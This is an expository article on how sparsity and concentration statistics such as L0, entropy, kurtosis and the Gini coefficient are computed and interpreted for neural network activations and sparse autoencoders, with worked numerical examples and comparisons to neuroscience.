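# What sparsity and concentration statistics reveal about neural network internals

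## What is being measured, and what would count as meaning something

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, each of which takes a numerical value for every input. Even a small language model produces thousands of these values for each word it processes, too many for anyone to read, so researchers summarize them with single numbers. Some of these numbers, called concentration statistics, measure how much of a vector's total is in a few of its entries. For example, the vectors (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both add up to 8, but a concentration statistic has different values for the two vectors because the first has its whole total in one entry. Concentration statistics include the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, as well as kurtosis, entropy and L0 (the number of non-zero entries).

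Researchers usually compute concentration because they hope it tracks whether a person could understand what a part of the network does, which is harder to measure.

### Neurons, features and attributions

A neuron adds up its inputs with learned weights and passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result for a given input is called the neuron's activation, and the vector of these values across a whole layer is also called an activation. In a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, text arrives as tokens (words or fragments of words), and the network keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. If an early layer adds a vector that marks the text as French, any later layer can use it until some layer cancels it by adding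 its opposite.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit with a single coherent meaning monosemantic.

Researchers look for meaning in directions in activation space rather than in individual neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction, which may involve many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen",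 as though one direction represented gender and another royalty.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues showed, in very small networks and on artificial data, that a network can represent more than m features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number h. If only the first feature is present, h is 1; if only the second, h is −1; if neither, h is 0. A ReLU applied to h reads off the first feature, and a ReLU applied to −h reads off the second. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both look absent. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, this happens on average once in 10,000 inputs, and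 the readout accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. If each occurs independently on half of inputs, the readout accounts for none of it. Sparsity entered the theory because superposition loses little information when features are rare.

An attribution is a score for how much each input token or internal component contributed to an output. Given "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal", an attribution method might assign nearly all the credit for the last word to the token "Socrates". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses this example to point out that even a very concentrated attribution like this one would explain little. The token is a name, the subject of a premise, a variable in an argument and a capitalised word, and the score does not distinguish between these roles.

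### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions that cut across neurons, researchers need a way to find them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide one-layer network trained on the activations of the network under study. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, trained an autoencoder with 4,096 hidden units on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. The hidden units are called latents. The separate name is useful because a latent may not match any feature of the network.

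Write h for an activation vector. The autoencoder then works as follows.

1. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix U and adds a bias b, which gives one number per latent.
2. An activation function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, leaving the latent vector z = σ(Uh + b).
3. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a vector in the original space, and sums the results with a constant: ĥ = Dz + c.
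4. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make the loss ‖h − ĥ‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁ small. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared L2 norm of the difference. The second is the sparsity penalty: the L1 norm of z (the sum of its absolute values) times a weight λ that the researcher picks.

An example from Shi and colleagues shows how three features can be recovered from two dimensions. The three feature directions lie in a plane at 120° to each other, and only the first feature is active, with value 2. The overlaps of h with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, so the decoder recovers the original values exactly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel, h is zero, and no decoder can recover the features.

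The main versions differ in how they set the sparsity of z:

- ReLU autoencoders rely on the L1 penalty, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active.
- TopK autoencoders keep the K largest values on each input and zero the rest.
- BatchTopK autoencoders keep the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so that K is only an average and single inputs may use more or fewer latents.
- JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent and zero everything below it, with a penalty on L0 itself.

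If the latents of a TopK autoencoder have an L0 of 32, that is because someone chose 32. The low L0 is evidence about the network only if something else improves along with it.

### From concentrated to interpretable

The inference in question is that if a vector is concentrated, the few entries that hold most of its total mean something. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the usual version, that a sparsity constraint "encourages each active feature to correspond to a specific, understandable concept".

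Some of the appeal of sparsity comes from neuroscience. Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons represent the world accurately with as few active neurons as possible. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) turned this idea into an algorithm that described small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. The algorithm minimised reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading the weights over many patterns (in essence the loss of step 4 above). The learned patterns were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like the receptive fields that physiologists had already found in simple cells of the primary visual cortex. Principal component analysis, which looks for uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, does not produce patterns like these.

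It is less clear how sparse activity in the cortex is. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) cites growing evidence of sparse activity across species and senses, but *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (2011) also notes reports of dense activity. The 2011 paper adds that there is no obvious absolute standard for calling a code sparse. The same problem arises when sparsity statistics are applied to artificial networks.

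The theory of features gives a more direct argument. Most properties are absent from most inputs. Arabic script, for example, makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. If few features are active on any given input, activations should look sparse along the right directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how sparsity helps identify those directions. Rotating the directions, and rotating the coefficients to match, gives the same activations, so without a preference for sparsity there is no reason to choose one set of directions over another. But if inputs tend to activate one coefficient at a time, most rotations spread that coefficient over many, which distinguishes the original directions from the rotated ones.

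This argument assumes that a network's features are sparse and concludes that a sparse code will help to find them. A sparse code that scores well has not necessarily found the network's own features, because several different sparse codes can reach about the same loss, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes. A sparse code may also be hard to interpret. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) reports that activations compress better in the directions of a sparse autoencoder than in principal components or random controls. This is decent evidence that sparsity fits the data, but it does not show whether a person could make sense of the directions.

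Even the most concentrated activations possible don't guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues trained language models with sparse activations, up to the limit where exactly one neuron is active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example in which four equally likely contexts, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training for prediction therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, because its loss is lower.

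*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a more positive result from applying a TopK rule to the neurons of a language model. Given only a description of a neuron, a language model could tell the neuron's active examples from its silent ones with a score of 0.866, where guessing gives 0.5. Neurons in a dense model of equal width scored 0.667. The gain is large, and because the models have equal width, it is hard to attribute to anything but sparsity. But it does not quite contradict the earlier failure, because the descriptions came from each neuron's strongest activations and the test also favoured strong examples. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when one inspects only their strongest activations.

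The remaining reason is that a person can take in an explanation with ten terms but not one with a thousand, even if each term is clear. Zhang and Wang treat brevity as a requirement in its own right, independent of whether units match concepts, and that seems correct. It justifies wanting a short list of terms, but it isn't evidence that the terms on the list are right. In the autoencoders they examined, the latents that accounted for the largest share of the activation were systematically less interpretable than the rest.

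### Four tests

"Interpretable" needs a testable definition. Researchers commonly use four kinds of test: recovering features planted in artificial data, matching a unit to a concept that people can put into words, intervening on the unit, and comparing the network with an untrained one. They can use any of these tests to judge a concentration statistic by computing the statistic for many units or autoencoders and checking whether it agrees with the test results.

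The most direct check is to test an autoencoder on artificial activations with known features. The researcher makes the activations by sparsely mixing a chosen set of directions, trains the autoencoder on them, and counts how many directions it recovers. Olshausen and Field did this with images composed of sparse pixels, gratings and overlapping wavelet-like patches, and recovered the components each time. Recovery was less reliable in a harder experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The autoencoders had as many latents as there were features and a matching sparsity. BatchTopK and JumpReLU versions explained about 67% of the variance and found 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK version found 99.9% of them. L0 would not have revealed this difference. The check is limited because real features may be nothing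 like the artificial ones.

Matching a unit to a concept is the easiest check to run on a real network, and researchers can start from the unit or from the concept. Automated interpretability starts from the unit. Researchers give a language model examples on which the unit is active, and the model writes a description, then uses it to predict where the unit is active in new text. The automated interpretability score measures how good those predictions are. Some versions count correct yes-or-no answers, while Bricken and colleagues correlated predicted with actual activation levels. They also had a person grade a smaller sample without knowing which units were neurons and which were latents. On a rubric where 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median grade was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, with 0 meaning that the person had no hypothesis about the unit.

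Sparse probing starts with a concept the researcher has named and looks for units that match it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from activations, and a sparse probe is restricted to a few units. If one neuron is enough to detect French, the network holds that information in one place, but the probe doesn't show whether the network uses it there.

Finding out whether a unit affects a network's output requires intervening on it. Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures what changes. Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations as the model generates text. Bricken and colleagues did both to a latent that is active mostly on Arabic script. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and pinning it at its highest observed value made the model produce Arabic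 script after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10. A concentration statistic passes this test if it predicts which units will have such effects and how large they will be.

The last check is whether the statistic separates a trained network from a null model, meaning a case that lacks the structure in question, such as a network with random weights. Early work by Olshausen and Field shows why this check is needed. Their coefficients had a kurtosis of 20 after training, but random, untrained patterns already gave 7.0. The procedure for computing the coefficients favours sparse ones whatever the patterns are, so part of the concentration did not come from learning.

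A statistic may pass one of these tests and fail another. Sparse probes find single neurons that detect French text in language models of very different sizes, but ablating such a neuron may have little effect. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, ablation raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, measured the disagreement on a larger scale, using 90 autoencoders trained on three language models. They gave each autoencoder an automated interpretability score and a steering score. For the steering score, a language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) was about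 0.30. Barring ties, the two scores therefore put a random pair of autoencoders in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation also depended on sparsity. It was 0.54 among autoencoders with about 50 active latents per token and indistinguishable from zero among those with 520 or more.

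## Choosing a formula: L0, norm ratios, entropy, kurtosis and the Gini coefficient

Wang, Hu and colleagues grouped their autoencoders by L0. With another concentration statistic, some of the autoencoders could have landed in different groups, because the common formulas often disagree about which of two vectors is more concentrated. Take two vectors of ten entries, each with a total of 20:

- A = (11, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)
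- B = (5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

A has one dominant entry, and the rest are small but nonzero. B has no dominant entry, but six of its ten entries are zero. B is more concentrated by L0, entropy and the Gini coefficient, while A is more concentrated by norm ratios and kurtosis. Both rankings are valid because "a few entries hold most of the total" can mean that one entry is much larger than the rest or that most entries are zero.

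### The formulas

Here aᵢ is the absolute value of entry xᵢ, and sᵢ is its share of the total, aᵢ / Σa. A has one share of 0.55 and nine of 0.05, and B has four shares of 0.25. The mean of the entries, m, is 2 for both. In the Gini formula, s₍₁₎ to s₍ₙ₎ are the shares sorted from smallest to largest.

| Statistic | Formula | Range for n entries | A | B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
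| L0 | number of aᵢ above 0 | 1 to n | 10 | 4 | B |
| L0 with cut-off ε = 2 | number of aᵢ above ε | 0 to n | 1 | 4 | A |
| L1 | Σ aᵢ | any positive number | 20 | 20 | tie |
| L2/L1 | √(Σ aᵢ²) / Σ aᵢ | 1/√n to 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | A |
| Hoyer measure | (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1) | 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.54 | A |
| Shannon entropy H | −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ | 0 to ln n | 1.68 | 1.39 | B |
| Exponential entropy | exp(H) | 1 to n | 5.3 | 4 | B |
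| Participation ratio | (L1/L2)² = 1 / Σ sᵢ² | 1 to n | 3.1 | 4 | A |
| Kurtosis | mean of (xᵢ − m)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − m)²]² | 1 to about n | 8.1 | 1.2 | A |
| Gini coefficient | 1 − 2 Σ s₍ₖ₎ (n − k + ½)/n | 0 to 1 − 1/n | 0.45 | 0.60 | B |

L2/L1, the Hoyer measure, kurtosis and Gini rise as concentration increases, while L0, both forms of entropy and the participation ratio fall. The ranges assume at least one non-zero entry, and kurtosis also requires that the entries are not all equal. An autoencoder produces a vector of zeros whenever no latent is active. L0 is then 0, and every statistic based on shares is undefined.

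L0 is the simplest of these and the most fragile. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider it unsuited to most practical settings, because an infinitesimal entry counts as much as a large one. This matters a great deal for the residual stream, where hardly any entry is exactly zero, but less for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, most of which are exactly zero on any input. The usual fix is to ignore small entries, but the result then depends on the cut-off. For example, ignoring entries of 2 or less reverses the ranking of A and B.

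L1 is useful as a training penalty, but it measures only the size of a vector. Dividing L2 by L1 removes the effect of size. Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* rescales this ratio to be 1 when a single entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have the same absolute value. Both can be written in terms of the participation ratio (PR): L2/L1 is 1/√PR, and the Hoyer measure is (√n − √PR)/(√n − 1). All three therefore give the same sparsity ranking for vectors with the same number of entries, so reporting a second one adds no evidence.

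*A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the Hoyer measure but remarks that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. A and B support this remark, since A has no zeros but scores higher than B, which has six.

Kurtosis is the only statistic in the table that subtracts the mean and keeps the signs of the entries. In A, the deviations from the mean are 9 once and −1 nine times. Their mean square is (81 + 9)/10 = 9 and their mean fourth power is (6,561 + 9)/10 = 657, so the kurtosis is 657/9², or 8.1. In B, the deviations are 3 four times and −2 six times, so the kurtosis is 42/6², or 1.2.

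Graphically, the Gini coefficient is twice the area between a diagonal line and a curve that plots the running share of the total against the fraction of entries counted, from smallest to largest. The curve matches the diagonal if all entries are equal and otherwise lies below it. For A, the sum in the formula is 0.275, so Gini is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. If k of the n entries are equal and the rest are zero, the formula reduces to 1 − k/n, which gives 0.60 for B.

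### Why the rankings differ

The measures disagree because they weight A's nine small entries differently. Those entries hold 45% of A's total, and entropy and Gini give them roughly that much weight. The participation ratio uses squared entries, which add up to 130. The nine 1s contribute only 9 of that, or 7%, so the ratio depends mostly on the 11.

Kurtosis goes further, because subtracting the mean removes the floor. Subtracting 1 from every entry of A gives (10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is as concentrated as a vector can be. Its Gini is 0.90, twice that of A, but both vectors have a kurtosis of 8.1. This is the highest kurtosis that ten numbers can have, and any vector with nine equal entries and one different entry reaches it. Examples include (1.001, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which is almost flat, and (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), where the different entry is the smallest.

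Kurtosis measures outliers. For values with a meaningful zero, such as ReLU activations, a high kurtosis does not establish that most entries are near zero.

### Effective numbers

L0, exponential entropy and the participation ratio look unrelated but are three cases of one formula from ecology. Ecologists wanted to count the species in a community without giving a species with two surviving members the same weight as one with two million. Their solution was the Hill number of order q:

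D_q = (Σ sᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here sᵢ is the share of species i, or of entry i of a vector. The order q sets how much small shares matter.

- At q = 0 every non-zero share contributes 1 to the sum, so D₀ is L0.
- At q = 1 the exponent is undefined, but the limit exists. The logarithm of D_q is ln(Σ sᵢ^q)/(1 − q), and both the top and the bottom of this fraction go to zero as q approaches 1. Taking the ratio of their derivatives gives −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, which is the entropy H, so D₁ is exp(H).
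- At q = 2 the formula is 1/Σ sᵢ². Since Σ sᵢ² = L2²/L1², this is the participation ratio.
- As q grows without limit, D_q approaches 1 divided by the largest share, or L1 divided by the largest entry.

Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, brought this family into signal processing and listed its properties. A Hill number never increases as its order increases. When k entries are equal and the rest are zero, every order gives k, so B is 4 at every order. A's values are 10, 5.3, 3.1 and 1.8 at orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity, falling below 4 at an order of about 1.4. A claim that a layer has "an effective number of 300 units" is therefore incomplete without the order.

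*The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that exponential entropy, the order-1 measure, equals L0 multiplied by an efficiency factor. This factor is exp(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the shares from an even split over the non-zero entries. It is 1 if all non-zero entries are equal and smaller the more uneven they are. For A it is about 0.53.

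Their motive is to deal with noise, since a measured signal usually has a long tail of tiny entries that all count towards L0. The entropy version is "immune" to such tails, as they put it, only if the tail holds little of the total. Suppose ten equal entries hold 99% of a vector's total, and 10,000 tiny ones split the remaining 1% equally. L0 is 10,010, exponential entropy is 11.3 and the participation ratio is 10.2. If the tail holds 10%, the participation ratio rises only to 12.3, but exponential entropy rises to about 28. That larger rise is a fault if the tail is noise, but the statistic can't show whether it is.

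Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, argue that order 1 is the principled choice for counting features. They note, among other reasons, that entropy is continuous, is highest when all features are equally important, and adds up over independent sets of features. But the logarithms of the other Hill numbers of positive, finite order have those properties too. They also cite entropy's link to the shortest average code length, which does single out order 1. That link is a good reason to prefer order 1 for questions about compression, but a weaker one for questions about how many units a person would have to look at.

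The participation ratio (PR) sets a minimum on how many entries can hold a given fraction of the total. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any r entries add up to at most √r × L2, so a set that holds a fraction t of the total must have at least t² × PR entries. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a more general bound of this kind in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* to decide how many weights to keep when they shrink a network. The true number of entries can be well above the minimum. For 90% of A's total, the bound requires at least 3 entries, but the true number is 8.

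Entropy also depends on how the shares are computed. Lopes points out that one can use squared entries, xᵢ²/Σx², instead of absolute values. With squared shares, A's exponential entropy falls from 5.3 to 1.5 while B's stays at 4, so A now counts as more concentrated than B. A paper that reports "the entropy of the activations" has to specify which shares it used.

Kurtosis is also related to the Hill numbers. The Hill number of order 2, computed on squared shares, is (Σx²)²/Σx⁴, which equals n divided by the kurtosis when the entries have a mean of zero.

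### Six criteria

With so many formulas available, one would like a principled way to choose. Hurley and Rickard collected six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, four of them from the economics of income inequality, and checked fifteen measures against them. Stated for a statistic that rises with concentration, the criteria are:

- Robin Hood: moving part of a larger entry to a smaller one, without making the rich entry poorer than the other, lowers the statistic.
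- Scaling: multiplying every entry by the same positive number leaves it unchanged.
- Rising Tide: adding the same positive amount to every entry lowers it, unless all entries were already equal.
- Cloning: joining a vector to an exact copy of itself leaves it unchanged.
- Bill Gates: once an entry is large enough, making it larger still raises the statistic.
- Babies: appending a zero raises it.

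Only the Gini coefficient met all six of Hurley and Rickard's criteria. The Hoyer measure failed only Cloning. L0 met Scaling and Babies, and L1 met only Rising Tide. Hurley and Rickard recommend the Gini coefficient on this basis, and their result is often used to justify choosing it.

The result applies to the fifteen formulas as written, and small changes to a formula can change which criteria it meets. Diao and colleagues proved that a family of norm ratios, which they call the PQ Index, also meets all six criteria. Its simplest member is 1 − L1/(L2√n), which equals 1 − √(PR/n), where PR is the participation ratio. The participation ratio therefore only needs to be divided by n to meet all six, as Gini does.

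Hurley and Rickard's comparison also uses a nonstandard formula for kurtosis, Σa⁴/(Σa²)², which doesn't subtract the mean and passes Rising Tide. Ordinary kurtosis fails that test because adding a constant leaves it unchanged. Raising the 11 in A to 1,000 also leaves it at 8.1, so it fails Bill Gates. Appending a zero to (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) lowers it from 8.1 to 3.7, so it fails Babies. It fails Robin Hood too. Moving 1 from the second entry of (11, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) to the last produces A and raises the kurtosis from 7.8 to 8.1, because evening out the small entries makes the large one stand out more.

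Two of the published results look like mistakes. Hurley and Rickard report that L2/L1 fails Rising Tide and the Hoyer measure passes, but for vectors with the same number of entries, the Hoyer measure rises whenever L2/L1 does. Adding 0.5 to each entry of (1, 3, 5) lowers L2/L1 from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires. They also report that Shannon entropy fails all six criteria. Their entropy formula rises as a vector becomes flatter, whereas they intended every measure in the comparison to fall, so these failures are weak evidence about how entropy would do with the right sign.

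### Which criteria suit a neural network

The criteria came from thinking about wealth, and each needs a separate argument before it applies to activations or attributions.

The Robin Hood criterion is close to a definition of concentration, and it is reasonable to want it wherever the sizes of entries matter. But it assumes that the entries share a unit. In a sparse autoencoder, doubling a latent's activation and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Hoyer notes the same freedom in matrix factorization and removes it by fixing a norm. Without some such convention, the sizes of two latents' activations can't be meaningfully compared.

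Scale invariance is nearly always desirable, because layers and models differ in the overall size of their activations. But a scale-invariant statistic gives a vector of negligible numbers the same score as a vector of large ones in the same proportions, so an attribution can be very concentrated and still account for almost none of the model's output.

Whether a statistic should satisfy Rising Tide depends on whether zero is meaningful. A ReLU activation of zero means that the unit is off, so adding a constant to every activation makes a real difference. For output weights over a vocabulary, adding the same constant to every token's score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a good statistic should not change either. Kurtosis has an advantage for these weights because adding a constant doesn't affect it.

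Hurley and Rickard call the cloning criterion somewhat controversial. They justify it by arguing that a statistic should converge as one draws more values from the same distribution. This reasoning suits a single unit measured over many inputs, where adding a second million similar tokens should not change the result. It doesn't suit a count of units, because two identical networks side by side use twice as many units as one, so L0 should double.

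Bill Gates is harmless in most uses, though it does mean that a single runaway unit can decide the score of a whole layer.

Babies, the property that adding zeros increases measured sparsity, causes the most trouble in practice. A sparse autoencoder often has dead latents, which are zero on every input. Adding a thousand of them doesn't change how the autoencoder represents its input, but it raises any statistic that satisfies Babies.

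One can't simply drop Babies and keep the rest, because the criteria are not independent. Hurley and Rickard proved that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning implies Babies. The second proof is short enough to follow on the vector (1, 3):

1. Join three copies, giving (1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3). By Cloning, the statistic is unchanged.
2. Divide the last copy among the other two in proportion, giving (1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 0, 0). Every step takes from a poorer or equal entry and gives to a richer or equal one, so by Robin Hood in reverse, the statistic rises.
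3. Multiply everything by ⅔, giving (1, 3, 1, 3, 0, 0). By Scaling, it is unchanged.
4. This is two copies of (1, 3, 0), so by Cloning again, the statistic is higher for (1, 3, 0) than for (1, 3).

A statistic that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling and does not change when zeros are added cannot satisfy Cloning. Exponential entropy and the participation ratio are examples. They measure how many entries hold the total, whereas Gini and the PQ Index measure how small a fraction of the entries hold it. No formula can measure both, and one that meets all six criteria measures the fraction.

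A network can have a low Gini coefficient and still be sparse in the everyday sense. *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (Goswami, Murthy and Das, 2016) gives the example of 1,000 nodes joined in a ring. The ring has only 1,000 of 499,500 possible connections, but every node has two, so the Gini coefficient of the connection counts is 0. Similarly, if each input to an autoencoder activates 32 of 4,096 latents and all latents are active equally often, the Gini coefficient of the firing rates is 0, although over 99% of latents are inactive on any input.

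### Gini and the width of the dictionary

Appending ten zeros to B shows how much Babies matters. B then has four 5s among twenty entries.

| Statistic | B | B with ten more zeros |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 4 |
| Exponential entropy | 4 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 4 |
| Hoyer measure | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Kurtosis | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The effective numbers don't change, while Gini rises by a third. Researchers often compare autoencoders whose dictionaries (sets of latents) differ in width by a factor of ten or more, and raw Gini values are unsuitable for this. If 40 latents are equally active on an input, Gini is 0.990 in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 0.9994 in one of 65,536, so the wider autoencoder looks sparser even though both have the same number of active latents.

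There is an easy correction. The factor (n − k + ½) in the Gini formula is an entry's rank counted from the largest, minus a half. Rearranging the formula gives

n(1 − G) = 2 × (average rank, weighted by share) − 1

and the right-hand side does not involve n. Appended zeros have no share, so they cannot affect it. When k entries are equal and the rest are zero, n(1 − G) is k, so it is an effective number like the others. It is 5.5 for A, and 4 for B with or without the extra zeros. Anyone reading a paper can apply the correction as long as the paper gives the width. A Gini of 0.99 corresponds to about 41 latents in a dictionary of 4,096 and about 655 in one of 65,536.

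### Kurtosis of a unit that is on or off

Kurtosis is easier to interpret when the vector holds one unit's activations over many inputs. Suppose the unit has the value a on a fraction p of inputs and is zero otherwise.

1. The mean is ap.
2. The unit deviates from the mean by a(1 − p) on a fraction p of inputs, and by −ap on the rest. The variance is a²p(1 − p).
3. The fourth moment about the mean is a⁴[p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴], which simplifies to a⁴p(1 − p)[1 − 3p(1 − p)].
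4. Dividing by the squared variance gives a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3.

If a unit outputs a fixed value a on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is about 1/p for small p. A unit active on 1% of inputs has a kurtosis of 98, and one active on 0.1% has a kurtosis of 998. The value of a cancels, so the kurtosis of such a unit depends only on how rarely it fires.

The Gini coefficient of the same unit is 1 − p, so the two units have Ginis of 0.99 and 0.999. Both statistics put them in the same order, but kurtosis separates rarely active units that Gini places close together near 1. Kurtosis changes little among units that are on more often, from 1 for a unit that is on half the time to 2.3 for one that is on a quarter of the time. Hurley and Rickard saw the same pattern when they filled vectors with random 0s and 1s. Their version of kurtosis hardly changed as zeros became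 more common, then rose sharply when almost all the entries were zero.

The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a unit that is on for 99% of inputs has the same kurtosis as one that is on for 1%. A unit that is on for between about 21% and 79% of inputs has a kurtosis below 3, the value for a Gaussian, even if it is exactly zero for most inputs.

Real units vary in strength when they are active, which raises kurtosis further. If the active values follow an exponential distribution, a unit active on a fraction p of inputs has a kurtosis of about 6/p, compared with 1/p for an on/off unit. A unit active on 1% of inputs then has a kurtosis of about 600, and a reader who assumed it was on/off would infer that it fires on only one input in 600.

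### Other quantities called Gini

Gini impurity, which decision-tree software uses to choose splits, is a different statistic from the Gini coefficient. It is 1 − Σ sᵢ², the chance that two random draws belong to different classes, which equals 1 − 1/PR. It rises as the shares become more even, whereas the Gini coefficient falls. Gini impurity is 0.68 for A and 0.75 for B, so B is less concentrated by this measure.

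The Gini of a classifier is 2 × AUC − 1, where AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 therefore has a Gini of 0.8. This Gini measures how well the probe separates two classes, not how many units it reads from.

The Gini coefficient comes in two versions. Some authors multiply it by n/(n − 1) so that a vector with a single non-zero entry scores exactly 1, which moves A from 0.45 to 0.50 and B from 0.60 to 0.67. The difference is negligible for long vectors, but it can matter for an attribution over a ten-word sentence.

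## Choosing what to compute it over: units or inputs, basis, cut-off and sample

Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same network and get different numbers because they must each choose which values to include. A layer's activations on a set of inputs form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. They can compute a Gini coefficient along a row, along a column or over the whole table, with or without subtracting a mean, and from a hundred inputs or a million.

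### Units or inputs

Population sparseness is the concentration of one input's activations across many units (a row of the table). Lifetime sparseness is the concentration of one unit's activations across many inputs (a column). The same formula serves for both, which makes them easy to confuse. Here are three cases with four inputs and four units, with one bracket per input:

| Case | Activations | Population Gini | Lifetime Gini |
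|---|---|---|---|
| One unit always on | (1,0,0,0) (1,0,0,0) (1,0,0,0) (1,0,0,0) | 0.75 | 0 |
| All units on for one input only | (1,1,1,1) (0,0,0,0) (0,0,0,0) (0,0,0,0) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Each unit on for its own input | (1,0,0,0) (0,1,0,0) (0,0,1,0) (0,0,0,1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The Gini coefficients are averages over the rows or columns with at least one nonzero entry. L0 averages 1 per input in every case, so it doesn't distinguish between the cases.

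The two measures also differ in real data. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, recorded 674 neurons in a late visual area of two macaques while the animals viewed 806 photographs of objects. The median excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 1.88 for a neuron across images (lifetime sparseness) and 9.61 for an image across neurons (population sparseness). Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, showed nearly the same images to AlexNet and VGG-16, two convolutional networks that classify images, and took the 674 units with the highest peaks from each of the last three layers. Population sparseness was similar to the monkeys', but lifetime sparseness was larger than population sparseness in every layer. Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics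 of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, also found larger lifetime sparseness in most of the last seven layers of a 19-layer VGG network.

Whether population sparseness exceeds lifetime sparseness depends on how one scales the units, so the order of the two measures alone does not show that units in these networks are more selective than neurons in the brain. Lehky and colleagues imagine 99 neurons that fire at 10 spikes per second to every image and one that fires at 100 to every image. The population kurtosis is then 98, the highest that 100 numbers can have, although no neuron distinguishes any image from any other. To guard against this, they divided each neuron's responses by its mean. The median population kurtosis fell only to 7.98, still well above the lifetime median of 1.88. When they divided by each neuron's standard deviation instead, population sparseness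 dropped below lifetime sparseness.

Rescaling also changes the order of the two kurtosis measures in the network, in the opposite direction. After Dong and Hu divided each unit's activations by its mean, population kurtosis exceeded lifetime kurtosis in most layers, as in the monkeys, largely because the division inflated units with tiny means. They suspect this result reflects noise and put more trust in a separate measure of how heavy the upper tail is, which gave the opposite order to the monkeys' with or without rescaling. So the contrast between brain and network holds for raw kurtosis, but it isn't robust enough to support a general claim about selectivity.

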